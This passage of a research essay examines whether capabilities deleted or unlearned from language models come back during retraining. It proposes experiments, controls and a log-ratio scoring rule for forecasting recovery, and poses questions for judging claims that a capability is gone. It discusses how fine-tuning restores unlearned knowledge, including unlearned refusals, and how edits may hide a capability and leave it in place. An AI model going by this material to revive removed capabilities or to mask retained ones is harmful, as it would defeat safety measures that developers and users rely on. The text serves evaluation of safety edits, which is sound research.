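The deletions being compared have to be the same size, because a larger one can look durable just because it damaged the whole model. Chen and colleagues deleted between 0.5% and 10% of the MLP weights of a 1-billion-parameter model. During retraining on retain data, the score for forgotten facts rose by 0.055 after the smallest deletion and by 0.026 after the largest. However, the largest deletion had also cut the model's score on everything else to 0.143, compared with 0.544 after the smallest, so the model may have been too damaged to relearn much of anything.

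### 2. One deletion or several

This prediction comes from the contrast between slow-growing tumours and strokes. If gradual deletion gives the surviving parts time to take over a capability, they should do so only when the training between deletions exercises that capability.

A fair test would delete the same heads from two copies of the network and give both the same amount of training. One copy loses all the heads before training starts. The other loses a quarter of them at a time and gets a quarter of the training after each deletion. If the second copy does not end with the higher score on the capability, the prediction is wrong. Repeating the test with training data that exclude the capability should shrink the difference.

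Engineers who compress networks have made a related comparison between pruning once and pruning in stages, with mixed results. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) found that pruning once and then retraining usually worked better for removing less than about 80% of the weights, while pruning in stages worked better at higher rates and in transformers. It also found that short, fixed periods of retraining between stages gave poor results. *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) reports that pruning an object-detection network in stages led to smaller losses and better recovery. According to *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), earlier work recommended one large cut followed by small ones.

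These results give the prediction little support. Safety edits usually delete a small share of the weights, and pruning in a single step often did better when the share was small. Safety edits also differ from compression because they remove the weights that one capability needs most, rather than those the network needs least.

### 3. Early loss that returns

Zebra finches that lost the brain region Nif sang almost normally two days later without practising. The equivalent in a network is damage that training can repair without any examples of the capability.

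Zero ablation probably causes more of this damage than mean ablation does. The second half of an MLP layer adds up what its neurons write:

output = *b* + Σ *wⱼhⱼ*

Here *hⱼ* is the activation of neuron *j*, *μⱼ* is its average activation, *wⱼ* holds the weights through which it writes to the stream, and *b* is a constant called the bias. Zero ablation removes *wⱼhⱼ*, while mean ablation removes only *wⱼ*(*hⱼ* − *μⱼ*). The difference, *wⱼμⱼ*, is the same for every text. If a neuron has an average activation of 2 and writes with a weight of 0.5, zero ablation leaves the output 1 lower than mean ablation does on every text, and raising the bias by 1 cancels this difference. The network could learn this correction by training on almost any text.

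*Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) makes the same correction by hand. It adds the deleted neurons' average activations to the bias and reports that the network then needs only minor fine-tuning. Many language models have no bias terms, so other weights would have to supply the constant.

An experimenter could zero-ablate a set of neurons in one copy of the network, mean-ablate the same set in another, and train both briefly on unrelated text. The averages should come from retain data. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the reference texts (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024), so averages over Korean text could leave a constant signal for Korean in place. If the argument is right, the zero-ablated copy should regain a larger share of its initial loss, and the two scores should converge. Equal shares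 would refute the second half of the prediction. The first half fails if neither copy gains more than a network that never had the capability.

Several studies have found that unrelated training revives capabilities after unlearning, but there is direct evidence against the prediction about zeros and means. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* found that replacing activations with zeros did less damage to image classifiers than replacing them with their means. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried adjusting the bias while pruning neurons to remove a capability, but this did not work well for one class of neurons in early tests. The prediction may therefore hold only for some components.

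### 4. Where the capability returns

After mice lost the patch of cortex for one whisker, other cells that already responded to that whisker took on a larger role. Lo and colleagues found "primed" neurons in DistilBERT, which are tentative evidence that neural networks do the same, but they identified those neurons only after retraining.

A forecast has to name in advance the units that will take over the lost capability. To test this by removing Korean from a network, the experimenter could first rank the units that will remain by how strongly they respond to Japanese, then delete the Korean components and retrain. The experimenter would then ablate the remaining units one at a time to see which ones Korean now depends on.

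The ranking has to identify these units better than a random choice of equally active units from the same layers. Otherwise, "related content" does not improve a forecast based on depth and activity.

### 5. When the network learned the capability

People adopted abroad as young children usually lose their first language completely. Even so, *Lost but not erased* cites studies in which Korean-born adults raised in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually fast. The advantage did not extend to grammar. The adoptees in Sweden scored lower when judging Korean sentences than Swedish speakers who had not been adopted. The speech models described earlier showed a comparable advantage in relearning.

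A network's training history also affects how easily it forgets. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned language models on the same four datasets but varied whether one dataset, a set of refusals to unsafe requests, came first, second, third or last. They then made the models unlearn the refusals. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last (the paper mentions one exception, but its figures show two). In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by only 0.18 when the refusals came last, compared with 5.3 to 7.9 for the other orders.

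The same paper proves that the effect of training history can grow as unlearning continues. In a simple linear model with one forget example, each step of gradient ascent multiplies the difference between two networks along that example's direction by 1 + ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the difference grows 117-fold in 50 steps. Two networks trained on the same data in different orders therefore can't both end up behaving like a network retrained without the example, so a forecast fitted to one training history may fail for another.

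Longer training could also make a clean edit easier. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) found that networks trained long past the point of memorising their data had more distinct gradients for the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained, so unlearning did less collateral damage.

The timing of the intervention is a different variable. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits from adding safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, got longer recovery times from starting late. They trained models on text from which they had filtered most medical documents, and added occasional steps of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. Recovery time was the number of tokens of medical research text a model needed to match an unfiltered model on such text. The table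 gives it as a multiple of the recovery time for filtering alone, with the number of gradient-ascent steps held fixed:

| Parameters | Start at 0% of training | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| 521 million | 13.5 | not tested | 16.0 |

None of these experiments deleted components that had learned the capability at different times. An experimenter could do this by putting the same Korean text in the first, middle or last fifth of training, then deleting the components that Korean most depends on. Equal recovery times would refute the prediction, but a difference in either direction would confirm it, so the prediction is weak. A more specific version is that capabilities learned later are relearned faster, as Rosati and colleagues found in their 160-million-parameter model.

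### 6. Waiting

Diaschisis has no counterpart in a network with frozen weights, so the network's score on fixed prompts should be the same after a month, apart from random sampling and small numerical differences between machines.

A larger change would refute the prediction, but a mistake in the test would be the more likely explanation. Someone may have updated the weights, connected the model to a search tool or changed the scoring. Users can also discover better prompts over time, which makes the model appear to recover even though it could have given the same answers on the first day. Repeating the original test is an easy way to detect these problems.

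### 7. What the training rewards

Monkeys that had stopped using a numb arm began using it again when Edward Taub restrained the other arm. In networks, training on the ablated capability changes the weights to improve it, while training on a competing task can repurpose the same units.

Kodama and colleagues found that, after gradient ascent in their small logical networks, a clause returned much faster when they trained on that clause than when they trained on the other clauses.

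One result from a language model appears to be an exception. After gradient ascent on a 1-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues found that retraining on retain data raised the score for forgotten facts by 0.198, while retraining on the forgotten facts themselves raised it by only 0.067. But the forget set was small, and one pass through it took about 50 steps, so the two models did not get equal training. A proper test would give both models the same number of steps and tune the learning rate for each. If retraining on the competing task (here, the retain data) still restored the capability as fast as retraining on the forgotten facts, the prediction would be wrong.

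### A study in five steps

One study could test all seven predictions and check whether anyone can forecast recovery times. The first step is to choose harmless capabilities to stand in for dangerous ones, so that a successful recovery creates no hazard. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) used Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. Spanish and the programming language Lisp have also served this purpose. The networks should learn the stand-ins during pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that unlearning destroyed knowledge from fine-tuning within the first epoch, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly, so results for one kind of knowledge may not carry over to the other.

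The second step is to train several networks from different random starting weights and edit copies of each. The edits should include whole and partial deletions, staged and single deletions, and zero and mean ablations.

Before any retraining, the forecasters record a predicted recovery time for each edited copy and a range they expect to contain the true value 80% of the time. In the same record, they specify the retraining data, the score that counts as recovery and when training will stop.

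To predict recovery, forecasters could use the alignment gap, weight distance or the share of a redundant set that the edit deleted. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) offers a score that is available before any edit and is based on the circuits that process the forget data. The paper tests the score on how hard the data are to unlearn, so whether it predicts relearning is unknown. *When Forgotten Facts Return* derives a formula for what a given round of fine-tuning will restore in networks that store facts as links. The formula assumes that the network responds linearly to small weight changes, which may not hold for long retraining.

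The fourth step is to retrain. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and reported the fastest relearning at each point, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the fastest learning rate and schedule for each model. If recovery takes thousands of steps, testing every 100 steps is frequent enough, and the experimenters can interpolate between tests. For example, if a model scores 68% at step 300 and 72% at step 400, it reaches 70% at about step 350.

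The last step is to score the forecasts on capabilities not used to develop the forecasting rule. Holding out some copies of the Korean model would be a much easier test, because all the copies share whatever is specific to Korean.

### Controls

The most important control is a network that never learned the capability. Lee and colleagues trained their original language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, but they trained the comparison model on only the English, so it had half as much training overall. In their arithmetic experiment, they replaced the missing problems with extra English text, which is the better design because it keeps the amount of training equal.

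Short tests can distinguish such a network from one that has kept its knowledge. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), an image classifier retrained without one class still scored 0% on that class after an epoch of training that included it, while the original scored 96%. The researchers froze the classifier's running normalisation averages so that they could not adapt to the new images and distort the result.

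If pretraining a second model costs too much, a possible substitute is a network with random weights trained to imitate the edited model's outputs. In some of Lee and colleagues' experiments, such networks relearned almost as slowly as models that had never seen the material. The substitute is imperfect because the network inherits any traces of the capability in the edited model's outputs.

Random deletions are another control. Ideally they match the edit in damage and change in the output, as those of Gong and colleagues did, but few random deletions harm a capability as much as a successful safety edit of the same size. Two random controls are therefore sensible, one the same size as the edit and one larger that does equal damage. If the network takes as long to recover from the larger deletion as from the edit, locating the capability achieved nothing beyond lowering the score.

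The experimenters should also put the deleted part back. Doing this immediately after the edit should restore the original network exactly, which confirms that nothing else changed. Putting it back after retraining is more informative. If performance improves, the part still contains something the network has not relearned, and if performance stays the same, other components have probably replaced it.

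A drop in performance after reinsertion is harder to interpret, because the rest of the network may have changed too much to work with the old part. The same problem arose in *Lost but not erased*, where the researchers exchanged layers between models. Before testing relearning, they froze nearly everything and trained the connections at the edges of the exchanged layers for 2,000 steps. A reinsertion test could do the same, as long as the text used for this training contains no examples of the capability.

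### Scoring a forecast

Recovery times can differ by a factor of a hundred, so errors should be ratios. A convenient measure is

error = log₂(observed recovery time / forecast recovery time)

An error of 1 means that recovery took twice as long as forecast, and −1 means that it took half as long.

In an invented example, the predictor is the share *s* of a redundant set that an edit deletes. A network that never learned Korean needs 32 million tokens to reach the threshold. Edited networks need 2 million tokens when *s* is 0.25, 4 million when it is 0.5 and 8 million when it is 0.75. Every additional quarter doubles the recovery time, which gives the rule

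forecast = never-trained time × 2^(4*s* − 5)

For comparison, a simple baseline ignores *s* and always forecasts one eighth of the never-trained time, the typical ratio for Korean. The forecasters then apply both rules to three new capabilities (times in millions of tokens):

| Capability | *s* | Never-trained time | Forecast | Baseline | Observed | Forecast error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
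| Multiplication | 0.25 | 48 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| Lisp | 0.75 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

For Spanish, the exponent is 4 × 0.75 − 5 = −2, so the forecast is a quarter of 40 million, or 10 million tokens. The network needs 20 million, twice the forecast, so log₂(20/10) = 1.

The average size of the error is 0.67 for the rule and 1 for the baseline, so a typical forecast is off by a factor of 1.6 with the rule and 2 with the baseline. The improvement is small, and three capabilities are too few to rule out luck. The study should also report overestimates of durability separately, because a developer who expects a safety edit to last 10 million tokens can accept it lasting 20 million but not 2 million.

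Some networks will not recover before training stops. If the Spanish run had ended at 16 million tokens without recovery, the error would be at least log₂(16/10) = 0.68. Leaving such runs out would make edits look less durable than they are, and treating them as permanent removals would make edits look more durable than they are. Testers should also check that about 80% of the observed times fall inside the predicted ranges.

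### Judging a claim that a capability is gone

A developer who announces that an edit has removed a dangerous capability should be able to answer the following questions.

- **Does the rest of the model still work?** When Chen and colleagues deleted the largest weights regardless of their role, the model's score for forgotten facts fell to 0.033, below the 0.060 of a model that had never seen them. Its score on everything else was zero. It had lost the ability to answer anything.

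- **Did the test change the wording and format?** In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), unlearned models got some science questions wrong in their original form. They answered 25% of these correctly in every other order of the answer options tried, compared with 6% for retrained models. A second set of questions showed no such effect. Wording matters too. Yu and colleagues made models unlearn one phrasing of an unsafe answer, and after four of six training orders the models remained likely to give another phrasing.

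- **Does the evidence go beyond the model's answers?** Lee and colleagues trained a model that knew Korean until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model that had never learned it. It still relearned Korean much faster.

- **Could the edit have added something that hides the capability?** *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that unlearning by training can create neurons that suppress the knowledge and leave it in place. Deleting weights can't add such neurons, but many published edits combine deletion with further training.

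- **Is a large initial drop the main evidence?** Glarou and Jaggi compared two ways of running the optimiser in their smallest model. One raised the loss on medical text by 10.99 and the other by only 0.47, yet the recovery times were almost equal. Nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

- **How does recovery compare with that of a never-trained model?** Faster recovery points to remnants, while slower recovery shows only that something is obstructing learning. The largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with gradient ascent needed 20 times as many tokens as the filtered one.

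- **How much training is that in absolute terms?** Those 20 times amounted to 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of the model's original training. The filtered model needed only 0.10 million, which is far too little text to teach medicine. Much of what it learned was probably the style of research papers, so a test of recovery should include questions about facts that the retraining text does not contain.

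- **Who chose the retraining data and settings?** The strongest evidence comes from testers who did not design the edit and who were free to choose both.
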